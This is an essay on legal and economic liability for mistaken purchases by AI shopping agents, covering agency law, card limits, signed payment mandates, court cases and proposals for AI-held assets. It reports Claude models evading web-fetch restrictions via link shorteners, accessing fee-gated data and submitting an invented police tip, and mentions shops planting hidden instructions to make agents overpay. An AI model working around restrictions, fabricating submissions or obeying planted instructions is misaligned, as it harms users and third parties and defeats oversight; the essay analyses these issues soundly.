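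This part of Kolt's argument applies less well to shopping than to running a business. A personal agent makes few purchases a day, and each has an amount, a seller and a date. The user can stop the payment for a £900 flight to Lisbon without understanding why the agent chose it. Scale can even make monitoring easier, because copies of the same agent tend to repeat the same mistake. If 2 per cent of purchases go wrong in the same way, a provider that inspects 100 at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one example. It can then correct the problem for every user.

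Kolt also says that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't prevent them. This is often true when people are monitored, because supervisors usually find out about a problem afterwards, but software can check an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for models that try to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A payment system could do the same with suspicious purchases if it could recognise them.

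*Enforcement* can mean dismissing an agent, imposing a legal penalty or damaging its reputation. Kolt argues that dismissal may be impractical if stopping the agent would cause large losses or the agent can resist. Neither problem is likely with a consumer's booking agent. The user can cancel its card without notice or severance pay, and the bank, not the agent, controls the card.

Punishment won't deter an AI agent. When an employer dismisses someone for stealing, the other employees notice. Cancelling one AI agent's card protects that user from further losses but doesn't change how other users' agents behave unless the provider changes the model. To work as a deterrent, a penalty has to influence the people who build the agent or decide to use it.

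### Limits in words and limits on payment

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that took unintended actions on real websites. Some submitted sensitive forms or exploited a basic software flaw. Others reached data behind a fee or an access control, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool.

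Most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. As Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. The report therefore shows that such behaviour happens, but not how often. The models were also doing tests and internal projects, not shopping for consumers.

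A case similar to the robot and the vase occurred in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned purchases, log-ins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model submitted an invented tip through a police page about an unsolved murder. A person with the same instructions would almost certainly have seen that they implied a ban on false evidence. The police website marked the tip as spam, and the department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted it more than 11 weeks later.

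Another case involved a price that the seller hadn't properly enforced. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, reported that Claude had obtained data from the US state of Georgia without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) explains that the data consisted of total vote counts, normally available for a fee, and that an old version of the website gave visitors a digital pass that let Claude in. Nobody had asked it to do this. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), Georgia's secretary of state's office disputes that Claude bypassed a paywall and says the information was free on another public site. On Anthropic's account, the site let the model in without payment, so a charge that a person would have recognised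 did not stop it.

A spending limit in a user's request has the same weakness. It works only if the agent understands it, keeps it in mind and treats it as binding. A card with a limit works even if the agent does none of these things, but it covers much less:

| What the agent does | "Spend no more than £150" in the request | Card with a total limit of £150 |
|---|---|---|
| Books a £400 flight | Prevented if the agent obeys | Prevented |
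| Books two £140 flights | Depends on how the agent reads the limit | Second booking prevented |
| Books the wrong day for £142 | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Agrees to pay £400 next month | Prevented if the agent obeys | Not prevented now |
| Sells the user's bicycle for too little | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Some payment systems also carry a signed record of what the user authorised, which can matter in a later dispute.

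Suppose the agent ignores a written limit once in 100 bookings and then overspends by £350 on average. This costs the user an average of £3.50 a booking. Clearer wording that halves the number of violations saves £1.75, while a card limit saves the full £3.50. But the card will occasionally refuse a £160 ticket the user would gladly have bought. If this happens once in 50 bookings and missing the ticket costs the user £40, the refusals cost 80p a booking. The card is still the better choice, and it is even better if the agent asks the user to raise the limit after a refusal.

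The link-shortening cases show that technical limits can fail too. Anthropic had restricted what the models' page-fetching tool could do, but the models found a route that the restriction didn't cover. While reviewing transcripts, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Rijo reports that new tools blocked every case Anthropic described, though this is weaker evidence that they would block workarounds nobody has seen yet.

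A persistent agent might try to get around a declined card by looking for another card saved in the user's browser, splitting the order between sellers, or choosing a seller that accepts payment later. A card limit is therefore much more reliable if the agent cannot access the user's other cards and shopping accounts, and if the limit applies to total spending instead of each purchase.

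## Who bears the loss from an unwanted contract

An AI agent with a £150 card limit can still book a £142 ticket for the wrong day. If the ticket is non-refundable, the user, the airline or the AI provider must bear the loss. Rasmusen studied the same problem with human agents and argued that the loss should usually fall on either the principal or the third party, depending on which could prevent the mistake more cheaply.

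### Care on both sides

In Rasmusen's model, the chance $f$ that the agent orders the wrong thing falls as either side takes more care. The principal can choose a better agent, give clearer instructions and check on progress. The third party has less control over the agent, but it is present when the agent places the order, so it can query anything odd or contact the principal. If $c_p$ and $c_t$ are what the two spend on care, and $X$ is the loss from a wrong order, the best outcome for them jointly minimises

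$$f(c_p, c_t)X + c_p + c_t$$

Both sides benefit from keeping this total low, because prices adjust. An airline that expects to pay for many wrong tickets will charge higher fares.

Suppose a wrong ticket costs £200 and the agent gets 10 per cent of bookings wrong. Either the user or the airline could cut the error rate to 4 per cent. The user would have to read the itinerary properly, which takes £3 worth of attention, and the airline would have to pay staff £8 to confirm the order. The two checks catch the same mistakes, so there is no point in doing both.

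| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss from errors | Total per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £20 | £20 |
| The user | £3 | £8 | £11 |
| The airline | £8 | £8 | £16 |

A user who has to pay for wrong tickets has reason to spend £3 on care to avoid £12 of expected loss. The airline would also take care if it had to pay, but this would cost £5 more per booking. The user should therefore bear the loss as the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

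### Why splitting the loss can fail

Splitting the cost of a wrong ticket equally may seem fairer, and it would work in this example because a user who bears half the loss still saves £6 by spending £3. But an equal split fails when care by both sides is worthwhile.

Suppose instead that each side's check costs £5 and the two checks catch different mistakes. Each check reduces the error rate by four percentage points, which is worth £8. The total cost per booking is £14 with both checks, £17 with one and £20 with neither. A party that bears a share $s$ of the loss saves only £8$s$ by checking, so it will check only if its share is above five-eighths. The two shares can't both be that large, and an equal split is the worst choice because neither side checks.

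The same thing happens when care varies continuously. The user's care is at its best level when another pound spent on it reduces the expected loss by exactly a pound:

$$-X\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_p} = 1$$

A user who bears only a share $s$ of the loss stops increasing $c_p$ earlier, at the point where $-sX\,\partial f/\partial c_p = 1$. For the same reason, the airline's incentive is too weak unless it bears the whole loss.

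Drawing on Holmström's 1982 work on teams, Rasmusen identifies two solutions, one of which is for a court to charge the full £200 to both sides so that each has the right incentive. But the extra £200 would have to go to someone else as a fine, and after a wrong booking the user and the airline would both prefer to keep the case out of court.

The other solution is to make liability depend on how careful each side was, as courts often do after accidents. For example, the airline might bear the loss if it skipped its check, and the user might bear it otherwise. The airline would then spend £5 to avoid an expected loss of at least £12, and the user, expecting the airline to check, would check too. A court would have to establish who checked what, which should be easier with software, which can log its checks, than it was with travel agents on the telephone.

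Ordinarily, a bad legal rule about contracts does limited harm because the parties can agree on a different one. Rasmusen explains that this is harder here because the agent whose mistakes caused the problem would also handle the user's side of any such agreement. An agent that overlooks the date of a flight can also overlook a clause about who pays for wrong dates. The user could avoid this by dealing with the airline directly, but would then lose the benefit of having an agent.

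This argument is somewhat weaker for AI agents. Users, providers, shops and card companies often have contracts with one another before an agent buys anything, and those contracts could specify who pays for the agent's mistakes. But users normally can't negotiate these terms.

### Orders the seller should question

Now suppose the agent books two seats on the same flight in the same passenger's name, much as Muse once booked a hotel room twice. The airline's computer could check for duplicates for £1. If that check cuts the error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, as the user's £3 check would, the total cost is £9 instead of £11. The airline should therefore bear the loss from orders like this one.

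In Rasmusen's example, a shop is selling a refrigerator for $400. An agent offers $700 if the shop can deliver it slightly sooner, and the shop knows that the agent's principal would not pay $300 extra for speed. Under the American rules Rasmusen relies on, an agent told to buy something without being given a price has authority to pay only the market price or a reasonable one, so the principal doesn't have to pay $700. If the agent had offered $450, the shop would have had little reason to suspect a mistake, and Rasmusen would make the principal pay.

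The agent's behavior can also make the seller the least-cost avoider. Rasmusen thinks a seller should not be able to enforce a contract against the principal if the seller knew the agent was drunk or colluded with the agent against the principal. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a shop that hides instructions in its web page to make agents overpay. The shop could prevent the loss at no cost by leaving the instructions out.

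These cases are easiest when a person sees the order. A shop assistant would notice the $700 offer without trying, but an automated checkout will accept it unless someone has programmed it not to. The £1 in the example therefore has to cover the cost of building the check, spread over all the orders it screens.

### Adding the provider

Rasmusen leaves out the provider, which may be able to prevent mistakes more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose the provider could compare the date in the user's request with the date on the itinerary before the agent pays, and that this costs £1 a booking and cuts the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent. The expected loss falls to £4, which brings the total cost to £5, so the provider should bear the loss from wrong tickets. Even if it raises its fee by the full £5, the user is £6 better off than when they had to check the itinerary and pay for the remaining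 mistakes.

The user and the provider deal with each other directly, so in theory they could agree on who bears the loss without help from the law. However, users can't easily tell how often an agent makes mistakes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. A user who clicks "accept" is poorly placed to negotiate a £200 guarantee.

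If the provider paid for every unwanted contract, users would have little reason to give clear instructions. Suppose one booking in 100 goes wrong because the user wrote "next Friday" when the date was unclear. Typing "18 December" would take 10p worth of effort and prevent £2 of expected loss, but the provider would bear that loss. It would be better for the provider to pay when its agent departs from a clear instruction, and for the user to pay when the instruction was ambiguous and asking about it would not have been worthwhile. The user should also pay after changing their mind, since nobody else could have prevented that more easily.

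A rule like this depends on reliable evidence of what the user asked for. It also needs a provider with enough money to pay.

### Actual and apparent authority

Courts usually ask whether the agent had authority to bind the principal, rather than calculating the cost of care. Rasmusen argues that their answers largely match the results of the least-cost-avoider principle, even though the legal categories are confusing and overlap.

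An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told it to do, including what it can reasonably infer from its instructions. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer gives an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to spend $150, because the document was urgent and the employer said nothing about price.

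Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, vary the example by giving the assistant a $100 limit. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded her authority and may owe her employer the extra $50. If the assistant is an AI agent, only its provider could repay the $50.

*Apparent authority* protects the third party when the principal's own conduct has led them to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, even if the principal has secretly forbidden the deal. In 1863 an agent bought 144 bales of cotton at 40 cents a pound. His principal had told him to pay 30 cents on average and not to take ownership until the cotton reached Memphis. Fire destroyed 90 of the bales before they could be loaded onto a boat. The US Supreme Court made the principal pay for them because the seller had no practical way to find out about the agent's instructions.

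A price limit in a user's prompt is also a secret instruction. If the user connects an agent to an airline account and a payment card, and the agent ignores a £150 limit and books an ordinary £400 ticket, the airline has no reason to doubt the order. By the reasoning in the cotton case, the user would have to pay the airline but could try to recover the extra £250 from the provider.

Authority can also outlast the principal's consent. Suppose a firm dismisses its sales agent without telling anyone, and he keeps making contracts in its name. A customer can enforce such a contract against the firm if they already knew him as its agent or had seen his letter of appointment, but not if they were a stranger who merely took his word for it. Rasmusen explains that it is cheaper for the firm to notify its customers and recover the letter than for customers to check every agent before each sale.

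An access token, a digital pass that lets an agent use someone's online account, is like the letter of appointment. Fortune points out that a token the user approved weeks ago may still let an agent buy something today, even if the current instruction is only to search. The shop can see that the token is valid but can't see the ban on buying, which stays in the provider's system. The shop therefore can't easily prevent the purchase. The provider probably can, by issuing a token that permits only searches.

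A principal may also have to pay after failing to object. In one American case, a club's secretary, acting without authority, ordered supplies for a restaurant company, but the club had regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them. The court held the club responsible. A user who ignores a bank's alerts about an agent's purchases could face a similar argument. A user who discovers that the agent booked the wrong flight but decides to take it has *ratified* the contract, which makes it binding as though the agent had been authorised from the start.

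### The manager who ordered cigars

Sometimes the third party doesn't know there is a principal. The best-known case is *Watteau v Fenwick* (1892). A man called Humble transferred his beer-house in Stockton-on-Tees to a firm of brewers and stayed on as its manager. His name remained over the door and on the licence. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters for the business, but over several years he also ordered cigars and Bovril on credit from a supplier who thought he was the owner.

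Humble had no actual authority to buy cigars, because the brewers had forbidden it. He had no apparent authority either, since the supplier had never heard of the brewers and so couldn't have relied on anything they did. The court still made the brewers pay £22 12s 6d. This is hard to explain with ordinary ideas about contracts, which require both parties to agree, but easier to explain by asking who could have prevented the unwanted purchase. The brewers chose Humble and could check what he ordered, while the supplier had no reason to suspect a problem.

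When an AI agent buys a plane ticket, the airline usually knows the passenger's name but may not know that software placed the order, which can make mistakes harder to spot. Rasmusen notes that a shop has less reason to question a $700 offer for a refrigerator if it thinks the buyer is spending his own money, since he might be in a hurry. Similarly, a person who orders 20 plane tickets may be organising a wedding, but an airline that knows an AI agent placed the order might check it. If an agent conceals that it is an AI, there is therefore a stronger case for leaving the loss with its user or provider.

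Human agents have good reason to reveal whom they represent. Desai and Riedl explain that if an agent conceals the principal's existence or identity, the third party can generally hold the agent to the contract too. A provider would instead have to design an AI agent to disclose that it is acting for someone and who that person is.

### Whether agency law fits software

Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as setting the limits of an AI agent's authority, keeping it loyal and telling third parties who its principal is. They don't think courts should apply agency law directly to AI agents. A person becomes a legal agent by agreeing to act for someone else under that person's control, and software can't agree to anything. The law's financial penalties don't deter software either.

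Some writers are optimistic about existing technology. Software can't buy from a shop unless the shop's system accepts the order, and that system can require whatever information the shop wants. In one of their examples, a user called Marla asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Her bank can alert her to any payment above $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. These safeguards are useful, but a dispute only decides who bears the loss, and Marla still needs a valid reason to dispute the charge.

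American legislation on electronic contracts avoids much of the difficulty by treating the software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each step. Two of these programs can make a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or saw the terms. According to the official commentary, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. On this view, a user whose agent buys a ticket has bought it, so the airline hardly needs to show that the agent had authority.

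The Act also has a rule about mistakes, but it is of little use to someone whose own agent made the mistake. An individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from what was received. This protects a traveller who types 10 instead of 1 on an airline's badly designed website, but it doesn't obviously protect one whose AI agent does so, because the individual made no error. That traveller would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

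The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to enact, also attributes an automated system's actions to the person using it unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But it takes a different approach to unexpected actions. Under an optional rule, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

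Under either law, a user would normally have to accept a plausible ticket for the wrong day. For the duplicate seats, the optional rule would release the user if they could not have expected the agent to book twice and the airline should have realised this, which is very close to Rasmusen's answer. Under the American Act, the same user would have to rely on the law of mistake.

When the seller's side of the deal is also automatic, it is hard to say what the seller "should have known". Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. The majority judged the case by what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, not by what someone watching the trades would have thought. He hadn't known of any mistake, so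 the exchange had no right to reverse the trades.

If courts applied this reasoning to shops, a seller would have little incentive to build the £1 check for absurd orders, because it could avoid blame by not looking. But the judges were considering a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and its programmer may have no idea what it will agree to.

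### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to provide better evidence of what a user authorised. It uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed records. The signature lets others check who approved a record and whether anyone has altered it since.

In the version that Google announced in September 2025, the seller and the user both signed a list of the exact items and prices if the user was present for the purchase. If the user was going to be absent, they signed an instruction in advance that set conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent could make only purchases that met those conditions. The bank and the card network also received a separate record showing that an AI agent was involved and whether the user had been present.

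These records could settle some disputes over a flight to Lisbon fairly easily, but not others:

| What went wrong | What the signed records would show | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for 18 December, and the agent bought a ticket for the 11th without asking | The instruction and the purchase don't match | The provider |
| The user asked for "next Friday" and meant the 18th, but the agent bought the 11th | The purchase fits one reading of the instruction | The user or the provider |
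| The user asked for the 18th but then approved a ticket for the 11th | The user signed for the wrong ticket | The user or the provider |
| The airline issued a ticket for a different flight from the one in the order | The order and the ticket don't match | The airline |
| The agent chose a worse flight because an airline paid a commission | Nothing unusual | The provider |

Wagman describes a family holiday that could go badly wrong even with perfect records. The user sets a $5,000 budget, and the agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It then accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. Every payment is authorised, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. Signatures can show what the user approved, but not whether the agent understood the user's preferences or had an outside incentive to ignore them.

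Wagman would therefore put more of the user's wishes into the mandate, including priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions such as never buying anything non-refundable without asking. This would help with the flights, but even a long mandate will have gaps.

Records can also be accurate but not linked to one another. In an example from Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's show the charge. All three may be correct, but none links the charge to that instruction. Fortune argues that a sound system would link the user's account, the particular agent and the task, check the limits before every action, and make any later change to the records detectable.

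The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user had delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require records that connect the shop, the provider and the payment company.

Mandates may help banks and sellers more than users. If a traveller signs a mandate for the wrong date after a quick glance, the airline has strong evidence that it did nothing wrong. The same records include the original request with the correct date, which would help the traveller in a claim against the provider, but only if the provider has agreed to pay for such mistakes or a court orders it to.

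### Disputing the charge

For most shoppers, who bears the loss depends in practice on whether the bank will refund the money. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But it defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, so the reasoning in the cotton case applies here too. If a customer gives someone a debit card or login, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Congress wrote both rules about people, but if banks treat AI agents the same way, purchases by an agent that a user has given access to a card will usually count as authorised.

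Banks regard a mistaken purchase by a customer's AI agent as authorised, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The article compares the agent to a person the customer has trusted with a credit card, whose payments the bank treats as authorised even if that person buys the wrong thing. American Express is the only credit-card provider that Kiplinger names as offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Much of the article relies on Aaron Painter, who recommends more identity checks and whose company, Nametag, sells them. These checks would help against a thief who takes over the agent, but not against an agent that misunderstands its real owner.

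A cardholder can also dispute a charge when the goods don't arrive or aren't what the seller agreed to supply, but this doesn't help if the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered. Wagman notes that under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, sellers handle deliveries and returns and the usual card protections still apply, but that existing procedures don't clearly settle who pays when an agent's judgement is at fault.

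Banks and regulators were still discussing who should bear the loss in November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, and that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This opinion is not a rule, but it agrees with the example in which the provider could prevent wrong tickets for £1.

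The card system isn't well designed to reach that result. A dispute over a card payment is mainly between the cardholder (here, the user) and the seller (the airline), with their banks as intermediaries. If the user loses, they pay for the wrong ticket. If the user wins, the airline normally pays, although it supplied what the agent ordered and could not see the user's instructions. The provider, which may have been able to prevent the mistake most easily, can stay out of the dispute.

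When card companies introduced chip cards, they made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman suggests this as a precedent for AI agents. A provider might have to pay if its agent buys without a signed mandate, and a seller might have to pay if it accepts an order that breaks a mandate's conditions.

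That would work well for prices and dates, which a computer can compare, but it would not settle whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was a reasonable choice. Wagman also doubts that the companies now writing the technical standards will allocate losses sensibly, because each would prefer someone else to pay.

### Whether a seller may refuse an agent

A seller worried about mistaken orders could refuse to deal with AI agents. Rasmusen expected third parties to refuse in doubtful cases if the law made them pay for agents' mistakes. Sellers may also have other motives. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping assistant in November 2025, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

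Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's web traffic that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

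Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had done so without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

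On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the hacking law punishes a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission. The judges regarded the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and found that it was the user's browser that contacted Amazon, so the user was the one entering Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser.

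The court stressed that its ruling was narrow: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result might differ for an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its provider's servers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, adds that the judges accepted that the assistant could not operate entirely on its own, because it needed both the user's directions and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

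The decision concerned hacking and did not address who pays for a mistaken order. But treating the assistant as the user's tool fits the approach of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A user who counts as the one entering Amazon's website will find it hard to argue that someone else placed the order.

The court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service and did not give agents a right to shop wherever they like. Ropes & Gray notes that breaking such terms can still lead to a claim for breach of contract. In an earlier dispute, hiQ had used automated tools to copy LinkedIn profiles. It won in the Ninth Circuit under the hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's terms. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A shop can also use technical measures, such as requiring a login or detecting automated visitors.

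On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its shop that month and took Perplexity back to court. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Perplexity's system works, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

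An airline that refuses every agent avoids mistaken orders but also loses good ones. If nine agent bookings in ten are right and each correct booking earns the airline £10, refusing them all costs it an average of £9 per booking. In the original example, the airline could have spent £8 to confirm the order, and a check for absurd orders costs only £1. But an airline can single out agents' orders for these checks only if the agents identify themselves.

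## Whether an AI system can bear responsibility itself

When an AI agent harms an outsider, a court can look to the user, the provider or a firm that deployed the agent. Some legal scholars want to add the AI agent itself to that list. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make a detailed case for this, which rests on three premises:

1. AI agents make harmful decisions that no person made or could reasonably have prevented.
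2. The law can let an AI agent hold assets, so that it has something to pay with.
3. The risk of losing those assets would improve its conduct.

The argument is about deterrence, so it doesn't require AI agents to be conscious or to deserve blame.

### Who made the decision

Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The company should pay if a manager ordered the attack or ignored obvious warnings. Usually, though, only the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it, so the law must be able to punish the employee too. Similarly, an AI agent may do harm that careful developers and users could not foresee.

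People may be able to prevent the harm an AI agent causes even though nobody reviews most of its decisions. Nobody at the provider chose the wrong date for the Lisbon flight, but the provider could have caught the mistake with a £1 check. A provider can also change every copy of its agent, while Wal-Mart can't retrain all its employees overnight. Since January 2026, people and companies sued in California over an AI system they built, altered or used can't defend themselves by blaming the system, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

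It can also be hard to work out which AI system to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks Claude to improve a slow internet connection. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of these systems connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives.

A penalty that falls on the wrong system is useless. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy whenever either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving. Copies of an AI agent could resemble the twins in either case, and nobody can yet reliably tell which.

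### Money of its own

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate, and the AI system in charge could give others narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. An airline would not need to know which copy of an agent had placed an order, because the certificate would identify the A-corp and a public record would identify its owners.

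The law could create such a company, but someone has to put money into it. If a user supplies £50 and a court takes it, the user loses £50. Arbel and colleagues would normally give the owners limited liability, so the owners would lose no more than they put in, however large the harm.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so takes too little care.

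Suppose an AI agent reserves seats on several flights while it compares them. If it forgets to release the ones it doesn't want, the airline loses £200 in sales. Let $x$ be the amount spent on care for each trip, in pounds, and suppose the chance of a loss is

$$p(x) = \frac{0.18}{1+x}$$

The best level of care for everyone together minimises $x + 200p(x)$, which gives $x = 5$. But an agent with only £50 can't pay more than that. Even if it cares about its money as a person would, it takes care as though the loss were £50, so it minimises $x + 50p(x)$, which gives $x = 2$.

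| Agent's assets | Care per trip | Chance of a loss | Average loss | Part the airline bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £5 | 3% | £6 | £0 |
| £50 | £2 | 6% | £12 | £9 |
| £0 | £0 | 18% | £36 | £36 |

The agent will also take on too many jobs. With £50, it spends £2 on care and pays £3 in damages per trip, on average. It will therefore accept any trip worth more than £5, although the full cost, including the airline's £9, is £14.

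Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes the agent pay only if it took too little care. Suppose a court requires £5 of care. An agent with a £60 fund would comply, even though the fund would cover less than a third of the loss, because the cheapest alternative would cost it about £5.57. However, the court would need reliable evidence of how careful the agent had been.

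### Whether losing money would deter it

Shavell's model assumes that the injurer wants to keep its money. An AI agent may not have been trained to value its money, but Arbel and colleagues think a penalty could still deter it. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and it can't run without computing power. A competent agent that knows a fine would leave it fewer resources for its goal therefore has a reason to avoid the fine.

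This is plausible for an agent that runs a business for months. If Claude's shop had to pay damages out of its stock budget, it would have less to sell the following week. It is much less plausible for an agent that books one flight, because the job ends when the ticket arrives and a court order six months later can't affect it.

The agent must also act on the incentive, and one strong model in Malenfant's game hardly did. The models that did respond were following payoffs given in their instructions, so their behavior is only weak evidence that they would respond to a fine outside the task.

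Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to help. A-corps with poor internal controls would waste their money and close. Those that survived would have AI systems that work towards coherent goals and so respond to incentives. But a company can also survive by hiding the harm it does, or by leaving outsiders with most of the cost, as the agent with £50 does.

Training an agent to protect its funds would make fines more effective, but it would also give the agent a reason to hide mistakes from its user, which is the conflict of interest the philosopher Matthew Oliver warned about. The third premise is therefore doubtful for a consumer's booking agent, and a fine would mainly influence whoever had to refill its funds.

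### Making someone else pay

*Vicarious liability* makes a principal pay for wrongs an agent commits while working for them, even if the principal did nothing wrong. Sykes explains in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* that without it, a business can profit from using agents who can't pay. In the example above, the business and its agent together shift £9 of cost per trip onto the airline. The business then looks cheaper to run than it is and grows too large.

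Whether vicarious liability also makes the agent more careful depends largely on what the principal can observe. An employer who can easily see how carefully an agent works can demand more care and dismiss an agent who refuses. Otherwise, only a bonus will make the agent more careful, as with the travel agent who had no money to lose. Sykes found that vicarious liability could even reduce care by lowering agents' pay, which gives them less to lose, but he thought this would rarely outweigh the benefits.

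A principal can't motivate an AI agent with a bonus or a pay cut, but can choose a better agent, test it and restrict what it does. A company that uses an AI agent to buy supplies can first test it on thousands of practice orders, while a consumer can do little more than choose a reputable provider, write clear instructions and set a card limit. Vicarious liability should therefore do more to make companies careful than to make consumers careful.

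Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American law can also hold principals liable for negligently choosing or supervising an agent. The provider could instead be liable for a defective product, often regardless of how careful the provider was. Gabison and Xian note that this fits the least-cost-avoider principle, because users may be unable to spot or fix a defect.

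Providers may object that they can't predict how customers will use their agents. This objection is reasonable from a company that supplies only the underlying model, which a customer then connects to its own tools, but less convincing from one that sells a finished shopping agent. The line between supplier and agent is already under dispute in court. PYMNTS reports that a court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

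A small provider may be judgment-proof too. *Compulsory insurance* would ensure that the airline gets its £200, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the agent is. If it can, and lowers the premium for a more careful agent, the insured party will spend £5 on care and pay a £6 premium. If it can't, the insured party has no reason to pay for care, so the chance of a loss rises to 18 per cent and the premium to £36. The agent is then less careful than it would be with a £50 fund and no insurance.

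The law would have to require this insurance, because someone with few assets has little reason to buy it. If an agent with £50 bought £200 of cover, three-quarters of the premium would pay for losses that the airline would otherwise bear. Insurers could probably observe some kinds of care, such as whether the software releases unused reservations, but they would need to retest the agent whenever the provider changed the model.

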